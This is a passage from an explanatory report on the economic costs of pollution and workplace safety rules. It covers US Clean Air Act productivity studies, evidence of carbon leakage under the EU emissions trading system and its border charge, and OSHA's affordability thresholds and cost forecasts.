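The data also miss some of the loss, because the plants that suffered most may have closed and dropped out. A polluting plant in a nonattainment county was 0.4 percentage points more likely to close in a given year, compared with an average closure rate of about 3.7% for all plants. Greenstone and colleagues assumed that closed plants had suffered worse productivity shocks than the typical plant, and calculated that including them would add about 0.7 points to the loss measured by revenue.

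With both corrections, they put the loss at 4.8%, but the steps they describe, adding 0.7 to 2.6 and then dividing by 0.65, give 5.1%. The correction for closures also looks too large. Plants close in attainment counties too, which hides losses in the comparison group in the same way. Only about a tenth of the closures in the regulated group were due to the rules, so most of the 0.7 points would probably cancel out, leaving a loss close to 4%.

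| Estimate | Loss of productivity | Lost output per year (2010 dollars) | Compared with all manufacturing profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving plants, measured by revenue | 2.6% | $11.0 billion | 4.7% |
| Corrected for prices | 4.0% | $17.2 billion | 7.3% |
| Corrected for prices and closures | 4.8% | $20.8 billion | 8.8% |

The dollar figures come from the output of polluting plants in nonattainment counties, which averaged $412.5 billion a year. If that was 4.8% lower than it would otherwise have been, output would have been 412.5 / (1 − 0.048), or $433.3 billion, so the plants lost $20.8 billion of output a year. That equals 8.8% of American manufacturers' pre-tax profits, which averaged $236 billion a year.

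As with the hypothetical firm earlier, the loss is a bigger share of profits than of output because profits are small relative to sales. For the regulated plants alone, the profit share must have been higher than 8.8%, since the $236 billion includes the profits of unregulated factories. A plant with a profit margin of 8% would lose 60% of its profit if it absorbed a cost equal to 4.8% of its revenue.

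But the price correction implies that customers paid about a third of the cost, so manufacturers' profits may have fallen by less than 8.8%.

### Where polluting industries went

The early studies that found little effect of local rules within the United States generally compared places at a single point in time. This is misleading because counties with dirty air often have suppliers, skilled workers and customers nearby, which make them good places to run a factory and can hide the effect of the rules. A 1996 study by the economist Vernon Henderson largely avoided this problem by following the same counties over time. It was also one of several to find that the air improved faster in nonattainment counties, so the rules had some effect.

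Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000), studied four industries that contribute to ozone: organic chemicals, plastic products, metal containers and wooden furniture. Nonattainment status reduced the number of new plants by 26% to 45%, depending on the industry and period. The industries with the largest plants responded most, and production shifted toward small single-plant firms, which regulators watched less closely.

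Existing plants in nonattainment counties, however, survived longer than before. They were exempt from the strictest equipment rules, which gave them a cost advantage over new plants. Greenstone and colleagues found a higher closure rate, perhaps because they covered more industries and pollutants. Firms that did build in nonattainment counties built large plants from the start, to avoid negotiating a new permit for each expansion. New organic chemical plants there had 79% more machinery than new plants in attainment counties, but among plants at least ten years old and built after 1968, those in nonattainment counties had 13% less.

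Greenstone's study covered all of manufacturing, with 1.75 million plant observations between 1967 and 1987. In the first 15 years of the rules, polluting industries in nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars) relative to those in attainment counties. The job losses came to 3.4% of manufacturing employment, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs. Plants that stayed open throughout also grew more slowly, so the effect didn't come only from where firms built new plants.

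Some of this cost fell on workers. Greenstone and colleagues cite Reed Walker's research on counties that entered nonattainment after Congress amended the law again in 1990. Workers at the newly regulated plants lost about $9 billion in earnings over the next eight years, through unemployment and lower wages.

### Why moves between counties are easier to detect

A plant that moves to a neighboring American county can have a yearly disadvantage at the new site (D in the earlier condition for a worthwhile move) close to zero. It keeps its customers, suppliers and legal system, pays similar wages and faces no tariff. A move abroad changes all of these, so fewer plants will move for the same saving on pollution control, and any effect is harder to separate from the effects of wages and trade policy.

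The data on counties are also much better than the data on countries. Counties entered or left nonattainment status more than 2,600 times between 1972 and 1993, all under one law and with one set of surveys covering their factories. Researchers who compare countries have fewer changes to study and, as Jaffe and colleagues complained, no good measure of how strict each country's rules are.

County comparisons also count relocated jobs twice. Suppose a plant with 100 jobs moves from a nonattainment county to an attainment county. One county loses 100 jobs and the other gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200, although the country has lost none. If all of the change Greenstone measured came from such moves, nonattainment counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs instead of 590,000, and the national loss would be zero.

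Greenstone could not tell how much production went abroad. He doubted that all of it went to attainment counties, because counties' ratings changed often enough that a firm couldn't count on escaping the rules by staying in the country. Steelworks and paper mills also require large investments that firms can't move. He suggested that differences in rules between countries would move production in the same way as differences between counties. The direction is plausible, but his figures can't show how large the effect would be, because D is much larger between countries.

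In a comment published with Becker and Henderson's 2001 paper, the economist Aart de Zeeuw pointed out another difference, which is that counties, unlike countries, have a government above them. A clean county that attracts enough polluting plants will exceed the federal limit and have to apply the strict rules itself. Nothing forces a country with lax rules to do the same, so a firm that does move abroad may keep its saving for longer.

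### Hidden costs in company accounts

The productivity losses are much larger than one would expect from the survey figures. Becker and Henderson made the comparison directly for organic chemicals and found that plants less than five years old had total production costs 17.7% higher in nonattainment counties than in attainment counties. In the 1992 PACE survey, air pollution control made up only 0.9% of the industry's operating costs, and this operating cost was no higher in nonattainment counties.

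The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 17.7% includes the cost of capital, and the survey sample had few young plants. For plants at least ten years old, the cost gap was about 10% at the cost-minimizing output but almost vanished at their actual sizes. Still, the survey had obvious omissions. Since 1992, for example, it had excluded projects whose main purpose was not environmental.

Engineering estimates can miss costs too. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American cement makers, whose plants are expensive to build. He argues that just adding up compliance costs ignores how regulation affects investment, the entry of new competitors and firms' market power.

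The highest estimates of hidden costs come from steel. Joshi, Krishnan and Lave, in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, analyzed data from 55 steel mills and interviewed managers and plant accountants. When a mill's visible compliance cost rose by $1, its total cost rose by $10 to $11, so $9 to $10 was recorded in other accounts. If that were true across manufacturing, a reported cost of 0.6% of sales would imply an actual cost of about 6%, and much of the argument that compliance costs are small would no longer hold.

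### Why the estimates disagree

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998) reached a very different answer in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*. They estimated how much a plant's production costs, excluding reported environmental spending, changed when that spending rose by $1. If that change is h, the true cost of a reported dollar is 1 + h. A positive h means there are hidden costs, and a negative h means the plant saved money elsewhere. In the table, the pooled estimates compare plants with one another as well as over time, while the fixed-effects estimates compare each plant only with itself over time. The Gray and Shadbegian figures are pooled estimates from 1994, which Morgenstern and colleagues report in dollars.

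| Industry | Gray and Shadbegian, pooled | Morgenstern and colleagues, pooled | Morgenstern and colleagues, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | $1.74 | $0.92 | $0.38 |
| Oil refining | $1.34 | $2.56 | $1.59 |
| Steel | $3.28 | $2.98 | $0.93 |
| Plastics | – | $0.87 | $1.38 |
| Average of the four | – | $1.57 | $0.73 |

Morgenstern and colleagues trust the fixed-effects figures because a pooled comparison can attribute the high costs of old or badly run plants to pollution rules. The same problem made Gray and Shadbegian's $1.50 estimate doubtful. In steel, using fixed effects instead of a pooled comparison lowers the estimate from almost $3 to less than $1.

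A second choice explains how an estimate can get as high as $10. An earlier study of steel mills, by Joshi, Lave and two other colleagues, assumed that a 1% rise in regulatory cost always raises total cost by the same percentage, which it estimated at 0.3%. In dollars, the effect of one more dollar of regulatory cost is then

0.3 × (total cost / regulatory cost)

For a mill whose regulatory cost is 3% of its total cost, this comes to $10. At 1%, it would be $30. The formula makes a dollar of compliance look most expensive at the plants that report the least, which Morgenstern and colleagues find implausible. That earlier study also pooled its plants and got $7 to $12. The later figure of $10 to $11 is so similar that the same objections may well apply.

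The fixed-effects method is vulnerable to errors in plants' reports, because a plant's reported spending may otherwise change little from year to year. Random errors push h toward zero. Morgenstern and colleagues answer that their average h was negative, so removing the errors would make it more negative and lower the estimated true cost. That argument doesn't apply to oil refining, where h was positive. Their results for single industries are also very uncertain. In refining, the 95% confidence interval for the true cost of a reported dollar is $0.43 to $2.75. Another version of *The Cost of Environmental Protection* puts the four-industry average at 82 cents, with a standard error of 42 cents.

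A hidden cost of $9 per reported dollar therefore seems unlikely for manufacturing in general, but the survey totals may still miss some costs. Morgenstern and colleagues measured how a plant's costs change when its reported spending rises, so their method can't detect costs that stay the same whatever the plant reports, or the cost of plants that were never built because of the rules. The rules as a whole could therefore cost much more than the survey total, even if each extra reported dollar costs a plant about a dollar. This may partly explain why Greenstone and colleagues found such large losses.

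### Porter's claim that rules can pay for themselves

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argues that well-designed environmental standards can lead to innovations that "partially or more than fully offset" the cost of complying, and can even give firms an advantage over foreign rivals that face weaker rules.

Porter and van der Linde argue that even firms that want profit can miss such improvements without a rule, because managers have limited attention and poor information. They add that pollution is often a sign of wasted material. They point to an EPA program that advised firms on efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of the projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out before joining.

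Their evidence is mostly individual cases. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, the company spent $250,000 on a new process that saved it $2.4 million a year. Robbins, a jewelry maker, spent $220,000 on a system that recycled its water, instead of about $500,000 on a conventional treatment plant, and then saved more than $115,000 a year. At a Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey, process changes raised yields by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, although the company later closed the plant.

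These cases show that savings happen, but not how often. Porter and van der Linde acknowledge that nobody had compiled a broad tally, and authors who pick examples to illustrate a claim will naturally pick successes. A study by Stephen Meyer found that American states with stricter environmental laws had stronger economies, but it didn't control for many other things that affect a state's economy.

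The plant data give some support to Porter's weaker claim of partial savings. Paper mills did well in both large studies. Their productivity rose in nonattainment counties, and an extra dollar of reported spending raised their total costs by only 38 cents. Oil refineries also had higher productivity under carbon monoxide rules, but losses from sulfur dioxide rules canceled out the gain.

The stronger claim that rules pay for themselves does not hold on average. It requires h to be −1 or lower, which Morgenstern and colleagues could firmly reject for their four industries combined, but not for paper alone. Greenstone and colleagues also concluded from their data that environmental rules do cost firms money.

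Porter could answer that he had in mind rules that set a target and let each firm decide how to meet it. In the period these studies cover, Clean Air Act regulators often told plants which equipment to install, which gave the plants little chance to find a cheaper way. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the kind of rule Porter meant.

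## Carbon prices in European industry

Pollution rules cost most American factories a few percent of sales or less. The European Union's carbon price could cost a cement plant many times that share, because making cement releases a lot of carbon dioxide. If American factories didn't relocate because their costs were small, Europe's heaviest emitters had much more reason to leave. Most economists who have looked for such relocation have not found it, but the EU also shielded those emitters from most of the cost.

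### How the trading system works

The EU launched its Emissions Trading System (ETS) in 2005. According to *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), it covers about 40% of the bloc's emissions, including those from power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe. The EU caps total emissions, lowers the cap each year and issues permits. Companies need one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade permits with one another. They buy about 57% of permits at auction and get the other 43% free. The free permits are meant to prevent carbon leakage, where a carbon price pushes production to countries without one, so that emissions move instead of falling.

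López Hernández (2026) explains in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* how many free permits a plant gets. For each of 52 products, officials set a benchmark equal to the average emissions per tonne of the cleanest 10% of plants. Plants in the most exposed sectors receive the benchmark amount for each tonne they produce, and buy permits for any emissions above that. Plants in less exposed sectors have received 30% of the benchmark amount. The EU decides which sectors are exposed based on their emissions and how much they trade, and its list includes some narrow product categories, such as concentrated tomato purée.

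### What permits cost a plant

A plant's carbon cost as a share of its sales is

p × (E − F) / R

Here p is the permit price, E is the plant's yearly emissions in tonnes, F is the number of free permits the plant receives, and R is its sales. Replacing R with spending on materials gives the cost as a share of that spending, the kind of measure Ederington and colleagues used for American factories.

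OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* put the price of a December 2026 permit at €79.51 in early July 2026. The table applies a price of €80 to two hypothetical plants. The first is a cement works that sells a million tonnes a year at €120 a tonne and emits 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. It gets free permits for 75% of its emissions, about the industry average under the EU's new benchmarks, according to MLex's *EU proposes updated emissions trading system benchmarks worth €4bn for industry*. The second is a food factory that burns gas to heat its ovens and gets free permits for 30% of its emissions.

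| | Cement works | Food factory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | €120 million | €120 million |
| Materials and fuel | €50 million | €60 million |
| Emissions | 600,000 tonnes | 6,000 tonnes |
| Cost without free permits | €48 million | €0.48 million |
| – as share of sales | 40% | 0.4% |
| – as share of materials | 96% | 0.8% |
| Cost with free permits | €12 million | €0.34 million |
| – as share of sales | 10% | 0.28% |
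| – as share of materials | 24% | 0.56% |

With or without free permits, the food factory's cost is about as small as the average American factory's spending on pollution control. The cement works would pay 40% of its sales without the permits, more than any ordinary profit margin could absorb. Even the 10% it pays with them exceeds many manufacturers' profit margins. The table doesn't include the extra that both plants pay for electricity because power companies pass on their own carbon costs.

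The permit price matters as much as the free permits. In 2016 the price was below €5, according to the think tank cep. At €5, the cement works would have paid 2.5% of its sales without free permits, and 0.25% if free permits had covered 90% of its emissions.

A cement company could also avoid much of the cost by importing clinker, the burnt material that is ground into cement, and continuing to grind it in Europe. *Leakage Protection for Carbon-Intensive Materials Post-2020* (Neuhoff, Acworth and colleagues, 2015) reports that 90% of cement's emissions are linked to clinker. In steel, 85% of emissions are linked to making the iron.

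### Looking for leakage in trade

In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage in the carbon embodied in traded goods. A product's embodied carbon includes what its maker emits and what the makers of its inputs emit. The standard way to calculate it for sector j is

e_j = d_j + Σ a_ij × e_i

The term d_j is sector j's own emissions per euro of output, and a_ij is what it spends on inputs from sector i per euro of output. Suppose a carmaker emits 0.05 kg of carbon dioxide per euro of sales and spends 10 cents of each euro on steel, which has 2 kg of embodied carbon dioxide per euro. If its other inputs have no embodied carbon dioxide, its cars have 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 kg per euro.

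Naegele and Zaklan combined records from the ETS with GTAP, a database of world trade and of what industries buy from one another. They measured trade in money, which can show lost business, and in embodied carbon, which can also show a switch to dirtier imports of the same value. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of how strictly the ETS affected each sector, in either net trade or trade between pairs of countries.

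Some sectors had high potential carbon costs. In preliminary work, the researchers estimated that the carbon in different products would cost between 0.1% and 50% of the product's price. The import share had not risen faster in sectors where this cost was higher. But the estimates priced all the carbon at a benchmark level, whether or not the producer had received free permits for it.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, used a similar measure and did find leakage. They studied the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding emissions limits for rich countries. Those limits raised the carbon embodied in these countries' imports from countries without limits by around 8%. Both results can be right, because Kyoto covered many national policies besides the ETS. A study of Kyoto also has to separate the treaty's effect from the rapid growth of exports from China,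 which had no binding limit.

### Profits, jobs and investment

Trade data cannot show which firms adjusted or how. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) reviews studies of individual firms and concludes that the ETS had only modest effects on profits and employment. The ETS still cut EU emissions by 14–16% between 2005 and 2020, relative to what they would have been without it.

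One of those studies, by Jonathan Colmer and colleagues, found that French manufacturers cut their emissions substantially without becoming less competitive. According to the investment firm Mirova, the manufacturers' total factor productivity stayed the same or rose slightly. The data cover only the system's first two phases, which ended in 2012. In Norway, researchers linked part of manufacturers' productivity gains to the free permits.

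Multinationals can shift production between plants they already own, so they are a good place to look for leakage. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) used the regional emissions data that companies reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, and found no evidence that the companies moved emissions out of the EU between 2007 and 2014. Clean Energy Wire has also reported on an analysis that found little sign of firms moving investment abroad because of the ETS.

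A London School of Economics paper, cited by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2015), estimated that a tenfold increase in the carbon price would reduce exports by only 0.5%. Dwyer notes that the price rose about tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. Among the trade and firm studies above, those that report dates use data from before this rise.

### The study that found leakage

Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023), in the European Central Bank working paper *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, by contrast, interpreted diverging emissions in the EU and elsewhere as evidence of leakage. Using emissions data for 2000 to 2016 from 43 countries and the rest of the world, they compared how emissions changed after 2005 in the EU's regulated industries and in the same industries elsewhere, allowing for each sector's and country's existing trends. The ETS reduced emissions in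 the regulated EU industries by about 6 percentage points relative to those industries abroad. Over the same period, emissions from carbon-intensive industries outside the EU rose by more than the EU's reduction.

Emissions can rise abroad even if no production has moved from Europe. If China builds a steelworks to supply its own construction firms, foreign emissions rise even though no European mill has lost an order. Naegele and Zaklan's method would not count that as leakage, because the steel never enters Europe's trade. Allowing for existing trends helps only if foreign industries would have kept growing at their earlier pace without Europe's carbon price. The size of the result is also hard to believe, because it would mean that a mostly low carbon price, with free permits for most industrial emissions, had displaced more emissions than it prevented.

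Still, a study of worldwide emissions can detect some leakage that trade data miss. If Europe burns less fuel, the world price of fuel may fall and other countries may burn more, even if no European factory closes or loses a customer.

Böning and colleagues also found that when emissions per euro of production rose, output fell more among companies in the EU than among companies elsewhere, and most among the European affiliates of multinationals. Part of this relationship may be automatic, because emissions per euro are calculated by dividing by output, a problem that also affected Gray and Shadbegian's early work on American factories. But this automatic effect should appear everywhere, and the relationship was much weaker or absent outside the EU, so the effect probably does not explain the whole difference.

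Their most useful result is that, in regulated industries, companies that bought carbon-intensive inputs inside the EU did worse, while those that bought them outside did better. For multinational affiliates, the pattern grew stronger as permits became more expensive. This could be consistent with what Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found, because company emissions data could miss a shift to foreign suppliers. A company that stops making clinker and buys it from an unrelated foreign firm adds nothing to its own emissions abroad.

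### Small costs or free permits

In *Why Does Emissions Trading Under the EU ETS not Affect Firms' Competitiveness?*, Joltreau and Sommerfeld surveyed the early research and sought to explain the lack of an effect. Carbon costs may have been too small to matter, as Jaffe and colleagues had argued about American pollution rules. Or they might have mattered in a few industries if the EU had not given those industries free permits.

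The first explanation is enough for a plant like the food factory, because its carbon cost is below 1% of sales at today's price even with no free permits.

Heavy industry is harder to judge because free permits removed so much of the carbon cost. Bruegel reports that these permits covered more than 90% of industrial emissions, and that carbon-intensive industries received more than they needed until 2012. Until then, F was larger than E in the formula above, so their carbon cost was negative. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 sectors made €26 billion to €46 billion in windfall profits between 2008 and 2019. A study of those years cannot show how steelmakers would respond to a carbon price they had to pay in full.

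But free permits do not remove every reason to produce less in Europe. A permit is worth its market price whether the plant uses it or sells it. If the cement works receives a fixed number of permits and makes one tonne less cement, it can sell 0.6 permits, worth €48 at today's price. It therefore has a reason to import some clinker, even if it would lose its permits by closing. Before 2021, free permits changed only after a significant change in a plant's capacity, so firms could do this to some extent. Since then, a 15% change in average output over two years has been enough to change the allocation, which makes shifting production abroad less attractive.

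The lack of leakage before 2017 is therefore some evidence for the small-cost explanation in heavy industry too. Firms could have profited by importing more and selling permits, but at €5 a permit the gain was small. This doesn't show that they would have stayed in Europe if permits had cost €80 and none had been free.

People who have read this evidence disagree about whether industries at risk of leakage should get free permits. Mirova argues that the French results weaken the case for them. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Eurometal's *European Commission to keep free allocations for steel, refining for 2026-30 unchanged*, said the ETS "has always provided effective protection" against leakage. Martin and colleagues, whose work on paying firms to stay came up earlier, took a middle position, concluding that the rules overcompensated many sectors. This implies that the EU could have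 withdrawn some free permits without losing the firms.

### The charge at the border

In 2026 the EU began to replace free permits with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). The charge is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones when they sell in the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Importers buy certificates at the ETS price for the emissions from making their goods. The first goods covered include cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen.

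With the charge, importers of these goods also pay the carbon cost that only European producers paid before. By the pass-through formulas given earlier, a European cement maker should therefore be able to pass much more of its carbon cost on to customers.

The protection has two gaps. A European steelmaker that exports still pays for its carbon, while its rivals in foreign markets may not. A European manufacturer that buys more expensive steel may also compete with imported machines made with steel that was not charged. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) accompanied a proposal to extend the charge to such downstream goods and to stop firms from circumventing it. On 1 December 2026, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the mechanism.

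Under existing law, the EU withdraws free permits for these industries by multiplying each plant's allocation by a factor that falls to zero in 2034. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving back 15% of the withdrawn permits from 2028 and ending free permits in 2038 instead. The table applies both schedules, as Eurometal reports them, to the hypothetical cement works. It assumes the permit price, the benchmark, and the plant's emissions and sales stay the same.

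| Year | Free-permit factor, existing law | Factor, July 2026 proposal | Cement works' cost as share of sales, existing law | Same, proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 11% | 11% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% | 13% | 13% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% | 25% | 22% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% | 32% | 29% |
| 2034 | 0% | 15% | 40% | 36% |
| 2038 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

As free permits are withdrawn, exports will be a better test than sales within Europe of whether the permits had been limiting leakage. Within Europe, the border charge rises as the permits disappear, so the effects of the two changes will be hard to separate. On exports, European producers lose the permits without gaining the protection of the charge.

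### The 2026 review

The July proposal, part of a wider review of the ETS, would also slow the fall in the emissions cap after 2030. Exposed industries outside the border charge, such as chemicals, glass and paper, had no end date for their free permits. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says they would remain eligible for up to 100% of the benchmark amount until 2038.

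The Commission wants firms to do more in return for free permits. From 2031, plants would have to invest the full value of those permits in cutting emissions within the EU. Firms that move production out of the EU would have to return permits, according to ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets. Having to return permits would raise the one-off cost of leaving, which is part of the earlier condition for a worthwhile move.

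Governments have already acted ahead of the full reform. New benchmarks adopted in June would have cut free permits by more than 16% on average compared with 2021, according to López Hernández, and several countries objected. In November, EU governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million free permits between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). At €80 each, these permits would be worth about €9.7 billion.

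The case for this extra help is based more on the costs firms expect than on measured leakage. Ten countries told the Commission in March that the ETS was an "existential risk" to key industries. Yet in June, *EU ETS free allowances* (Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher, 2026) described free permits as still in surplus and discussed whether producers should sell, keep or use them. Producers with spare permits have not yet had to pay €80 for each tonne they emit.

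Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that the proposal would create far more permits than companies need between 2031 and 2040, which would lower the carbon price. If so, the cement works would pay less than the table shows, and the carbon price would again be too low to show how the full cost would affect industry.

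## Workplace safety rules in the United States

The EU shielded its heaviest emitters from most of the carbon price because it feared they would leave. American law limits the cost of workplace health rules more directly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that writes these rules, must show that an industry can afford a rule before imposing it, so it publishes the expected cost as a share of each industry's revenue and profit. For a few rules, researchers later checked what firms had paid.

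The costs of OSHA's rules are low partly because of this requirement. It should prevent any rule that would ruin an industry from taking effect, so we can't learn how firms would respond to such a rule by studying the ones that do take effect.

### What OSHA must show

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that courts consider a rule feasible only if the typical firm can install the necessary controls in most of its operations and the cost does not threaten the industry's existence or cause massive disruption. A feasible rule can still reduce profits and put some firms out of business.

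The textile industry argued that OSHA also had to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs. In 1981 the Supreme Court rejected this argument for health rules, so the main legal limit on their cost is what an industry can afford.

OSHA has to show industry by industry that firms can comply with its rules. After it tightened the limit on lead in workplace air in 1978, an appeals court sent the rule back for 38 industries in which OSHA had not adequately shown this. According to the D.C. Circuit (1991), OSHA announced in December 1981 that the limit was feasible in all but nine of those industries, which it needed to study further.

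### The 1% and 10% screen

OSHA spreads a rule's one-off costs over several years, adds the yearly running costs, and compares the total with the industry's yearly revenue and profit. It generally considers a rule affordable if its yearly cost is below 1% of revenue or 10% of profit, according to the D.C. Circuit's *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). These thresholds are OSHA's own rule of thumb and do not come from the 1970 law. OSHA describes the benchmark as "fairly modest", and it examines industries that exceed it more closely rather than exempting them.

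The two limits are equal for an industry with a 10% profit margin, and the profit limit is stricter when the margin is lower. The hypothetical firm from earlier, with revenue of 100, profit of 8 and a compliance cost of 1, is at the revenue limit but would lose 12.5% of its profit, so OSHA would examine its industry further.

In that further analysis, OSHA considers whether customers would accept higher prices and whether foreign rivals would take business away. Its 1992 rule on cadmium, a toxic metal, shows how much cost it will accept. The few shops that coat parts with cadmium mechanically would have had to raise prices by about 10% to recover their compliance costs. OSHA still found the rule affordable because plating is a tiny part of a car's price and carmakers would probably pay the increase.

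Makers of nickel-cadmium batteries needed only 1% more revenue to cover their compliance costs, but strong foreign competition limited how far they could raise prices. OSHA expected them to lose some profit but not to close plants. American producers of cadmium pigments still had 70% to 80% of the domestic market even though imports reportedly sold for 15% to 30% less. A small additional cost was therefore unlikely to drive them out.

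### Silica and heat

Workers who cut stone or concrete, or handle sand, breathe in silica dust, which can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an irreversible lung disease. In 2016 OSHA cut the exposure limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. It expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year.

Industry groups challenged the rule for three industries. OSHA had estimated that compliance would cost at most 5.62% of profit in any branch of the foundry industry and 3.66% in any branch of construction. For hydraulic fracturing, it estimated a cost of 0.56% of revenue, or 7.94% of profit. That estimate covered a broader group of oil and gas service firms, so the percentages for fracturing companies alone may have been different.

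The D.C. Circuit noted that doubling OSHA's cost estimates for foundries, or tripling those for construction, would have put them only just over the 10% threshold. For fracturing, an increase of about 26% would have been enough. OSHA acknowledged that small fracturing firms and very small foundries were already above the thresholds. After examining them further, it concluded that the rule would not cause massive disruption in either industry. The court upheld the rule on cost.

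Critics thought OSHA's estimates were far too low, and consultants whose work the industry cited calculated much higher costs for foundries. Critics also objected that OSHA treated small businesses as scaled-down versions of large ones, even though some costs, such as hiring a specialist to measure dust, are nearly as high for a small firm as for a large one. The judges asked only whether OSHA had enough evidence for its estimates, so the ruling does not show that those estimates were correct.

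OSHA's own estimate of the total yearly cost also rose, from about $658 million in the proposal to $1.06 billion in the final rule, an increase of 61%, according to American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*. If the final estimate had been too low by the same proportion, fracturing would have been well over the profit threshold. Still, the rule covered more than 650,000 businesses and other organizations, so the average cost was only about $1,600 a year each. OSHA applies stricter thresholds to small firms, 1% of revenue or 5% of profit. Costs exceeded the revenue threshold in one industry and the profit threshold in 15, so OSHA had to analyze the effect on small firms in more detail.

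OSHA has also proposed a rule to protect workers from heat, and it would have to meet the same legal test. The rule was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026). OSHA can take enforcement action without it, because the 1970 law already requires employers to protect workers from serious recognized hazards. In June, OSHA extended its heat inspection program through 2031, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031* (2026).

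### Cotton dust

OSHA's 1978 limit on cotton dust is the best-known case of an OSHA rule that cost less than expected. Textile workers who breathed the dust for years often developed byssinosis, or brown lung disease, which makes breathing difficult and can be fatal. *Regulations at Work* (Feldman, 2011), a review for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that more than 50,000 workers had the disease in the early 1970s. The rule lowered the limit from 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic meter of air to 200 for making yarn, 750 for weaving and 500 for most other work.

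OSHA's consultants forecast that mills would spend $550 million on equipment and $171 million a year, and the industry said the true cost would be higher. A 1983 study put the actual figures at $245 million and $83 million a year. Feldman concludes that the rule cost less than half what the consultants had predicted.

The gap was probably wider, because the forecasts were in 1977 dollars and the later figures were probably in 1982 dollars. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the forecast at $280.3 million a year and the actual cost at $82.8 million a year, both in 1982 dollars. Prices rose by roughly 60% from 1977 to 1982, which would raise the consultants' $171 million to about $270 million. If the later figures are in 1982 dollars, the mills spent about 30% of the forecast, not half.

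The forecast assumed that mills would keep their old machines and add covers, ventilation and filters, but many rebuilt or replaced the machines. The new ones produced less dust, needed fewer workers and less floor space, and made better cloth. Feldman reports that they were seven times faster on average. OSHA had also overestimated how many workers were exposed to the dust.

But foreign competition was growing quickly, and the mills needed to modernize anyway. So it is hard to say how much of a new machine's price was a cost of the rule, as with the steelmaker's new furnace.

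The same problem arises in measuring the rule's effect on output and imports. American mills were already losing ground to foreign producers, so a fall in output or a rise in imports after 1978 would not by itself show that the rule caused it. The more direct evidence suggests a small effect. Before the rule took effect, people worried that small mills would struggle to borrow for new equipment and that business would shift to newer plants. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that these effects were modest and that the industry could generally bear them.

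The health benefits were large. A 1983 study found only 1,710 cases of brown lung, compared with a government estimate of 51,290 in 1978. The exact decline is uncertain because the two figures come from different studies, but the 1983 figure was far below the more than 29,000 cases OSHA had expected to remain.

### Forecast and actual costs

The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with results for eight rules. In some cases it looked only at the industry where compliance seemed hardest. Both figures in each row are in dollars of the same year.

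| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Cost found later |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974), chemical and plastics makers | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead (1978), smelters of scrap lead | $150 million of equipment | At most $20 million |
| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more than forecast |
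| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |
| Grain dust (1987), grain elevators and mills | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Not enough data |
| Power presses (1988), manufacturers | $49–77 million a year | Almost nothing, as hardly any firms adopted the device |
| Maintenance platforms (1989), tall buildings | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

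Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, can cause liver cancer. OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1, although both the industry and OSHA's own consultant argued that this was impossible. OSHA gave firms seven years to install all the controls, but they took about 18 months. Most of the reduction came from familiar methods, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating work. Within a year, one company was also selling a new "stripping" process that improved PVC production and reduced workers' exposure. Production costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, but both changes were modest.

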